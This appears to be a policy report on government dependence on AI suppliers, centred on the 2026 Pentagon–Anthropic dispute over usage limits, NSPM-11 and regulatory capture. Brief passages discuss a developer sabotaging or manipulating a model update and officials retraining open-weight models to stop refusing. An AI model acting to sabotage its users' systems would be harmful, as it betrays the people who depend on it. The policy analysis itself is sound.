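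This method may suit biology better, because a model can be excellent at most jobs without knowing much about dangerous viruses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on such text much better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. It is uncertain whether this would work for a model like Kimi K3, which has at least 2 trillion parameters and can work out more of what it was never taught.

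These safeguards weaken the open letter's argument, because security teams use some of the same skills as attackers. A developer that removes those skills makes its model less useful for defence. Moonshot's model was safer to have in circulation but less useful to customers testing their own networks. The loss would be smaller in biology, where few users need the dangerous knowledge and a developer could offer it separately to the laboratories that do.

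A safeguard in one open model also offers little protection if another developer publishes an equally capable model without it. For example, Moonshot's restraint over exploits doesn't stop people from using Z.ai's GLM 5.3 to write them.

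## Does reliance on a few suppliers weaken the state?

The American armed forces and intelligence agencies want the strongest models, and they buy them from the same few companies as everyone else. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the company whose model it relied on for classified work. Court records of the dispute show in unusual detail how a government can come to depend on an AI supplier and what it can do about that dependence.

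### Classified work and two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts this history, mostly from facts neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

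The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei said surveillance law predated AI and didn't deal with what AI made possible, so a lawful use could still intrude badly on Americans' privacy. His concern about autonomous weapons was reliability, because Claude made mistakes and a mistake with a weapon could be grave. He also offered to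 help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

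Distrust also grew when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record doesn't show that anyone at the company tried to stop it.

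### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Calling the company a danger to the armed forces is hard to reconcile with treating it as essential to them.

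Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

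### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March, and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
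| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | Open disagreement about a contract is not sabotage | Anthropic's motive doesn't matter |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government also broke the rules for making such a designation. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

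The most important finding for other governments is about whether a supplier could switch off a model during a war. Michael's assessment warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not reach, alter or shut it down, or see what soldiers asked it. The government then raised a narrower fear, that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

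The judges in Washington took that risk more seriously. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for them that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. The law covers technology that someone may "manipulate" so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage and malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that a company manipulates how a model works when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

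Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude almost any of them after a contract dispute.

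The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the laws were different. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't apply to the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour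 in three major cases since 2018.

### What it cost to change supplier

Michael acknowledged to reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", which would have been unwise even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had by then moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models and expected to finish by the end of the month. That would be about seven months after Trump's order.

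The Pentagon could still use Claude during those months. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, notes that the military used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. A supplier that stopped at once would have caused much more trouble, as Anthropic's commercial customers learned in June, when the export-control order cut off their access to Fable 5 within hours.

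It is hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that users of Maven, a military system run by the software company Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and gave no test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the way the Pentagon had set up GenAI.mil, which couldn't run AI agents or connect to email, rather than the models it offered.

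The Pentagon also had trouble doing without one Anthropic product. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos and offered it to government agencies. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software flaws. ChatGPT could replace Claude for writing reports, but for a while no other company had a model like Mythos. A government with several suppliers can still depend on one of them for an ability the others lack.

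In October, 17 former senior security officials from both parties' administrations cited Mythos in a court brief as an example of what the country could lose by excluding Anthropic. They also argued that developers will be reluctant to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

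Michael sees the opposite risk. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a company whose product weapons makers can't use is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. If the terms were that broad, he would have a strong practical case for buying from someone else. But RedState, which is unsympathetic to Anthropic, reports that the company did permit weapons development, and the court record describes only the two narrower limits by the end of the talks. In any case, the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, as Lin said, and Amodei had offered to help.

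### What NSPM-11 tells agencies to buy

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum to the national security agencies, on 5 June. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and deals with most of the problems that the dispute had exposed. Its main instructions on suppliers, from the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), are:

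- **Several suppliers.** Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must update their purchasing procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".
- **Different kinds of supplier.** Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source technology from companies "large and small", and may build their own where commercial products don't suit the mission.
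- **No outside off switch.** Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or weaken a system that the armed forces depend on. Nobody may make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Termination.** Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. This includes companies working as subcontractors.

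Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep using something like Mythos if its head gave the reasons in writing.

The rule against an off switch is easy to apply to a model installed on the government's own machines. Claude Gov already seems to comply, based on the evidence Lin accepted. The rule is harder to apply to a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can always cut off access, and a contract only gives the government a claim against the developer afterwards. It is less clear whether a model's trained refusals "prevent use" of a system. If they do, agencies would have to ask every supplier for a version that refuses nothing lawful, which is close to what the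 Pentagon asked of Anthropic.

The instructions also conflict. An agency that ends its contract with a leading developer has one fewer supplier, and the remaining companies may be more alike because they have all accepted the same terms. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The answer depends on how much better Anthropic's models are than the alternatives, and that gap changes quickly.

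### Buying from rivals to gain leverage

In the other half of that article, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Since the government can't build a leading model itself, it tries to influence the companies that can, which Nguyen calls "manufacturing leverage". It offers them large contracts, intelligence about threats and help against distillation. It also threatens to end their contracts, and it hires several rivals so that no single company becomes a chokepoint.

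This explains the memorandum well, and the Anthropic case suggests how much leverage a government can get. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because defence contractors and related customers would leave. The Pentagon's influence over other companies therefore threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Government lawyers conceded that the most extreme part of that threat, the ban on all commercial dealings, had no legal basis.

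Anthropic didn't give in, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation that CNBC's interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. This suggests that a leading AI company can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived all the measures against it, because Lin's injunction had protected it from the broadest ones since March. The extra suppliers were useful because they let the Pentagon leave Anthropic, but the Pentagon still couldn't make Anthropic change its terms.

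### How different are the eight suppliers?

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives the number of companies but does not name them. Michael's comments in September show that OpenAI and xAI were already supplying models for Maven.

The Pentagon's eight agreements are a big improvement on one, but they don't necessarily provide eight substitutes. An "AI company" may train models, rent out computers or make chips. If one company hosts a model that another trained, losing either could stop the service. To judge how varied its suppliers are, the Pentagon would need to list who trained each model, whose data centre it runs in, whose chips it needs and what the supplier forbids.

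The answers to the last question may be more alike than the dispute with Anthropic suggests. OpenAI said in its national security principles, published in July, that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two are very close to the limits Anthropic refused to drop.

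The Pentagon may have accepted different wording from OpenAI, or the contracts may let officials decide what counts as a violation. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards reportedly agreed between OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater". He was attacking a rival, and he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the Pentagon has spent seven months swapping one supplier with these restrictions for another. If they are weaker, the Pentagon has gained more freedom, and OpenAI has overstated them in public.

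Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They acted in their personal capacities, but these companies need their engineers, and if many engineers object to the same military use, several suppliers could refuse it at about the same time.

### Three suppliers and a shared cause

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the Pentagon has n suppliers, any of which could do the work, and each has a chance q of being unavailable at some point in a given year. Assume, to keep it simple, that a supplier lost in that year stays unavailable until the end of it. If the suppliers fail independently, the chance that the Pentagon loses all of them is q^n. With three suppliers and a 5 percent chance for each, that is:

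0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent

The Pentagon would expect to lose all three about once in 8,000 years. Now add a cause that would stop every supplier at once, with a yearly chance c. The chance of losing them all becomes:

P = c + (1 − c) × q^n

If c is 2 percent, P is about 2.01 percent, or about once in 50 years. As the table shows, the number of suppliers matters little after the first few.

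| Number of suppliers | All lost, if failures are independent | All lost, with a 2 percent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| 8 | less than one in 20 billion | 2.0% |

These probabilities are made up, but similar numbers would show the same pattern. Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk that adding suppliers can remove. After that, the Pentagon would gain more by halving the risk that all suppliers share than by signing five more contracts.

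Several things could stop many suppliers together:

- **The same cloud.** Two developers may rent space from one cloud company, so a fault or an attack there would stop both.
- **The same chips.** Most leading models run on Nvidia's chips. A shortage would not stop existing machines, but it would limit how many more the Pentagon could add in a crisis.
- **The same flaw.** An attack that works on one model may work on others, which is the monoculture problem that Corrigan described.
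- **The same refusal.** Suppliers with similar rules could all reject one kind of work, though they would probably continue with everything else.
- **The same order.** The government could restrict several models at once, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's in June.

The memorandum's rule against off switches deals with the companies' power over the models. Officials would need other measures, such as spare machines or a second data centre run by a different company, to deal with a chip shortage or a flaw that every model shares.

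The calculation also assumes that the Pentagon can change suppliers immediately. In 2026 the change took about seven months. If a sole supplier had a 5 percent chance each year of stopping without notice, and replacing it took seven months, the Pentagon would lose an average of about 11 days of service a year. If a second model were already installed and tested, and switching to it took one day, the average loss would be a little over an hour. Most of that benefit comes from installing and testing the model in advance, so a signed agreement with a company whose model nobody has yet connected to Maven provides very little of it.

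### What open weights would add

An open-weight model would protect the Pentagon from some of these shared causes, because nobody can withdraw a copy that officials already hold. Officials can also retrain the model to stop refusing military tasks, without having to negotiate with its developer. NSPM-11 allows agencies to use open-source technology, and a downloaded model meets the rule against off switches almost automatically.

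A closed model can also run on government machines without a connection to its developer, as Claude Gov did. Compared with a model run this way, open weights mainly add the freedom over maintenance that Dahlgren described. A ministry could try to buy the right to change a closed model, but the developer would probably charge a lot.

Suppose that half of the 2 percent shared risk in the calculation comes from company refusals and government orders, and the other half from chips, data centres and flaws the models share. An open-weight reserve would remove most of the first half, so the chance of losing everything would fall from about 2 percent to about 1 percent. The reserve would still need chips and a data centre. If the Pentagon kept it in the same building as the closed models, a power failure could stop them all.

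A reserve also needs people to maintain it. A closed supplier normally provides engineers, fixes and a better model every few months. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have to provide any of this unless users pay for support, and it may stop releasing models. The Pentagon would also have to accept weaker performance on some work. It is unlikely to use Chinese models for classified tasks, and Amazon's Ergo is far behind the best closed models on very long tasks. Ergo may be good enough for translating documents or summarising reports during an emergency, but it would be a poor substitute for an agent running a long cyber operation.

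### The defence industry as a warning

The Pentagon has let its choice of suppliers shrink before. Defence spending fell after the Cold War, and in 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told company executives at a dinner that the government could no longer support them all. A wave of mergers followed. According to the Pentagon's 2022 review of competition in the industry, the number of leading aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5. With so few companies left, officials often get only one or two bids for a large weapon, and they can't easily let a contractor fail.

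The mergers saved money at first, but new companies could not easily replace the old ones because a fighter aircraft takes decades to develop and maintain. An AI industry that shrank to two or three developers might be just as hard to rebuild if each new model cost billions of dollars to train. The Army's assault aircraft programme also shows that a customer with few suppliers can protect itself by buying the technical data it needs for maintenance. For AI, a government might buy the right to retrain a model or to keep it after a contract ends.

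The comparison has limits. The Pentagon is the main customer of the big defence contractors, so it can shape what they build and has some power over which of them survive. AI companies earn most of their money elsewhere, which makes them harder to control, as Anthropic showed. But it also means the Pentagon can stop buying from one of them without putting it out of business.

AI models are also much easier to replace than aircraft. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models in about seven months, whereas replacing a fleet of fighters would take many years. And the makers of aircraft and missiles don't usually tell the armed forces which lawful missions they may carry out. Defence contractors competed mainly on price and quality, so governments can learn little from the history of their mergers about what to do when several AI suppliers compete on both but set the same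 limits on use.

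## Who gains power when officials and a few companies work closely?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who should decide how the armed forces use a model. But officials and AI companies can also cooperate too closely. A government can shield a company from competitors, and the company can give officials influence over a technology they couldn't have built themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen says the Biden administration planned such a bargain. In March 2026 David Sacks endorsed the claim in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group.

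### What Andreessen says he heard

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials expected the AI industry to consist of "two or three big companies working closely with the government". He said officials would put these companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. TechCrunch (2024) reported that he also said officials had told him outright not to fund AI start-ups. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, published by Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, discloses that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in the outlet.

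Andreessen told the New York Times in January 2025 that the meetings took place in May 2024, according to the interview excerpts in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He and Horowitz couldn't see President Biden but met people he described as very senior. Horowitz has said they met officials including Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, according to a transcript in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Neither man says in these interviews which official made the remarks about a few companies.

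Andreessen's wording became stronger over time. He gave an early public version about two months after the meetings, in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the podcast in which he and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. The table compares his words there, as Fortune quoted them, with his later interviews, including one with Joe Rogan that appears in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*.

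| When and where he spoke | What he said about officials' intentions |
|---|---|
| July 2024, his own podcast | They would create an "OPEC of AI", through either ignorance or malevolence |
| Later in 2024, Joe Rogan's podcast | They would completely control "a small number of large companies" |
| December 2024, Bari Weiss's podcast | They would protect and control two or three big companies |
| January 2025, New York Times | They would regulate two or three large companies and allow no start-ups |

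In July, Andreessen was still asking whether officials wanted a cartel or didn't understand what they were doing. If they had told him their plan in May, he would already have known the answer, though the question may have been rhetorical. He may have heard what he expected to hear in the meetings. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2023), he had argued that big companies were lobbying for AI rules to keep out start-ups and open-source developers.

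Horowitz's version is narrower. In the July 2024 podcast, he complained that White House staff thought they knew "only a few companies will be able to field big models", which is a forecast rather than a policy. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* in February 2026, he told AWG that he had warned an official that regulating AI models would amount to outlawing mathematics. He said the official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

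Andreessen had described the same exchange in 2024. Both men have told this part fairly consistently for 19 months, so an official probably did say something like it. But in Horowitz's account, the official described what a government could do and said nothing about reserving AI for a few companies.

### The denials

Sam Altman appeared on Weiss's podcast soon after Andreessen. When asked about the supposed plan, he said, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He had been in meetings with Biden officials and other AI companies, and said nobody had proposed such a plan, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

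Altman had a reason to deny it, since OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. He also couldn't know what officials had told Andreessen when he wasn't there. But Trump had already won the election, so Altman had little to gain from defending Biden's staff, and in the same interview he called the administration "not that effective".

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, listened to a clip of Andreessen's account in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said he had met Andreessen once but wasn't sure whether that was the meeting Andreessen described. He remembered Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition. Buchanan pointed to the administration's record, which he said showed that it wanted many competitors, but he did not directly contradict the quotation.

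Buchanan and two other Biden AI officials, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, later went to work for Anthropic. Sacks has cited such moves to support Andreessen's story. They are a fair reason to ask how close officials were to the company, but a job taken in 2025 is poor evidence of what someone said in May 2024. Outsiders can't establish who said what without notes or a recording of the meetings.

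### What the Biden administration did

The public record shows that Biden's staff did pay most attention to large companies. In May 2023, officials including Vice-President Kamala Harris, Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo met the heads of AI companies (The White House, 2023). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies there, and they wouldn't answer detailed questions about what came of the meeting, according to Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris*.

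In late April 2024, shortly before Andreessen's meetings, the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. Andreessen's firm, a16z, wrote in an opinion article that none of the 22 members represented a start-up, and that every AI company on the board was either one of the world's largest or had substantial funding from one. The firm's investments give it an interest in the matter, but it was right that a board like this would hear little from small developers. However, the board's job was to give advice, not to decide who could build models.

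National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, is stronger evidence of a preference for the biggest developers. In it, Biden urged security agencies to adopt frontier models or risk "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also told the government to invest in AI systems, speed up permits for AI infrastructure and reduce risks to institutions with the "requisite scale" to develop frontier models.

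Corrigan, the Georgetown analyst who warned of a digital monoculture, criticised the memorandum in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*. American governments had usually paid for basic research that companies neglected, and left the market to choose among the results. He argued that Biden's officials were instead helping rich companies do more of what they already did. If the government made data centres and power cheaper, those companies would have less reason to look for methods that needed less of either. Smaller models might also suit the government's scattered computer systems better.

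His argument is about subsidy, which can help large companies grow without forbidding anyone else to compete. Nothing he quotes from the memorandum would have banned start-ups or open models. In July 2024 the same administration advised that the evidence then available did not justify restricting open-weight models. Buchanan also says that under its rules for buying AI, agencies were to use a wide range of suppliers, and that Biden's 2023 order had a long section on competition.

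Buchanan accepted that the cost of large models pushes the industry towards big companies. An official who said only two or three companies would be able to build the strongest models may have meant it as a prediction, but an investor in start-ups might well have heard it as a threat. That would reconcile most of the accounts, though not Andreessen's claim that officials promised to stop start-ups from succeeding. The record shows that officials preferred to deal with a few companies, but not that they planned to outlaw the rest.

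### When companies shape the rules

In Andreessen's account, officials would both protect the companies and control them. Protecting them raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage.

Heath's article on the chokepoint state in Just Security explains how the June 2026 executive order could give leading AI companies more power. Trump told the Treasury and other agencies to design the review of new models "with AI developers" and named no other group. The leading companies could therefore help decide who counts as a trusted partner, and then benefit from early access themselves. Heath quotes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being chosen. This is easier for a company with good lobbyists than for a university laboratory.

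Heath also expects large companies to prefer informal deals to detailed laws, as long as they trust their access to the White House. Altman publicly welcomed the order, and on the day Trump signed it, OpenAI released its own nine-page proposal for frontier AI.

Events since then fit this account only partly. Smaller laboratories were indeed left out of the August briefing. But the review covers the leading closed companies and exempts American open-weight developers, including many of their challengers. If the leading companies were writing the rules, they would probably have chosen terms that favored them more.

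Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for open models, but the company hadn't explained how the framework would work. Advocates of open models also worry about the campaign against distillation, because officials who treat distillation as theft could end up restricting models whose developers had copied nothing.

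Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a state bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. The stricter version would have cost Anthropic money, which is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. But a rich company may accept an expensive rule if its poorer competitors can't afford it.

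Sacks has made that charge since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In August 2026 he compared an AI regulator to a "DMV", the American office where drivers queue for licences. He argued that developers would have to wait for their models to be approved, while China imposed no such delay. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute and defends regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even with food safety rules.

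Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and others cover only the most capable models.

The strength of this reply depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds. Suppose the duties on large developers cost $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, would pay about 0.03 percent of its revenue. A challenger with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion of development spending over three years would fall into the same tier of the FRONTIER Act and pay a third of its revenue, or about 6 percent of its yearly development budget. If its revenue were $49 million, it would avoid these duties.

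The $20 million figure is invented, and a lighter rule would matter much less. Buchanan says some chief executives estimated that Biden's requirement to share safety tests took one day of an employee's work. He says the companies didn't ask for the requirement or know it was coming. A burden so small could not keep competitors out. Continuous outside inspection would cost far more, so lawmakers would need to introduce such duties gradually as a company grew.

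One objection, which a16z raised in 2024, applies even to gradual thresholds. A large company can praise small open developers knowing that the rules will apply to them once they become serious competitors. This is true of any rule based on capability, even a good one, because a model that can compete with the best may also be as dangerous. Whether a rule reflects capture therefore depends on whether its duties match the danger and also apply to Anthropic and OpenAI.

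Companies' views on security also tend to follow their commercial interests. According to the a16z article, Microsoft used to question the safety of open-source software, and its former chief executive Steve Ballmer called the rival operating system Linux "a cancer". But in July 2026 Microsoft published the open letter in favour of open weights.

Opponents of regulation lobby as well. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm, which manages $90 billion, as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional staff. Sriram Krishnan, a former investor at the firm, helped Sacks produce the 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025). If investors persuade officials to leave their companies' models untested, they have shaped policy to their advantage, as a company does when it writes its own licence.

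### When a president can reward and punish

A president who can delay a model's release, or decide who gets it early, might use that power against political opponents. The companies may not want to help, but they may have too much to lose by refusing.

Conner's article for the Center for American Progress describes what secrecy would allow. Before an election, officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials might also secretly demand changes to a model's output about politics before they let the company release it.

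Conner presents these cases as hypothetical. The concern has some basis in the Pentagon dispute, in which a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The talks over GPT-5.6 also show how little outsiders would learn about secret demands. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The changes may all have been sensible protections against hacking, but the public record would look the same if officials had also asked for friendlier answers about the president.

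Vague standards make political pressure easier. Dean Ball, the former adviser who called the system informal licensing, argued in June that even the officials making the decisions didn't know what standard a powerful model had to meet. He expected them to keep saying no until they had one. A company that can't show it has met a standard has to rely on officials' goodwill, which they can withhold for any reason.

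Government ownership of AI companies could make matters worse by creating a conflict of interest. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and delaying a competitor's model raised that company's value by 2 percent. The government's shares would gain $1.5 billion from a decision that officials had supposedly made for security reasons. Techdirt quotes the commentator Tim Miller as saying that Trump had suggested the government might take a percentage of AI companies, as it had done with the chipmaker Intel. Miller gave no details, so it's unclear whether Trump had a definite plan.

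Public ownership could also let taxpayers share in the profits of AI. A government could reduce its conflict of interest by holding shares across the whole industry through an independent fund that has no say in which models companies may release.

Techdirt, which is fiercely hostile to Trump and to both investors, points out that his administration has gone further than the one Andreessen and Horowitz feared. It found no public sign that either man regretted endorsing him. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes government review before release as a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. Both parties seem to find this kind of control more attractive once they have it, so safeguards shouldn't depend on who is president.

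### Why officials want discretion

Officials sometimes have to act before a rule is published. No rule had been written for Mythos when Anthropic announced the model in April. According to Platformer, the White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. Each added company would have been another place where thieves might get at the model.

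Officials may also know things they can't make public. Suppose an intelligence agency discovers Chinese hackers in the network of a software company that wants early access. If officials reject the company and publish the reason, the hackers will learn that someone has noticed them and may change their methods. A public notice about a jailbreak could likewise show people how to use it before the developer fixes it.

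Officials also have a more general reason to work closely with the companies. Buchanan notes that the American government paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space technology, radar and GPS, and so understood them from the start. Private companies paid for modern AI, so officials have to learn about new models from the people who build them, and those people won't describe an unreleased product in a public hearing.

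These are good reasons to keep some facts secret for a time. But judges and members of Congress can read classified evidence in private, so one group of officials doesn't have to make every decision alone.

### Safeguards against both dangers

The most useful reform would be to publish the criteria for restricting a model and choosing its early users. Officials could still keep the test questions and intelligence secret. The criteria for early users might include how many people depend on an organisation's software, whether it can repair flaws quickly and how well it would protect the model. A political party would then have to qualify on the same terms as its opponent, and a small software company could see why it had been turned down. Outsiders could also see whether a requirement seemed tailored to one developer's existing practice.

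The court review that Conner proposes would have to be fast. Anthropic waited more than five months for the district court's final ruling on its Pentagon designation, far longer than a leading model usually keeps its lead. A judge could decide within days whether to suspend a restriction, as the court in San Francisco did with parts of the Pentagon's action in March, and hear the full case later.

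Courts offer less protection against capture, because a company that benefits from a rule has no reason to sue, and excluded competitors and customers might not be able to. Congress could give them a clear right to challenge the government's choice of partners.

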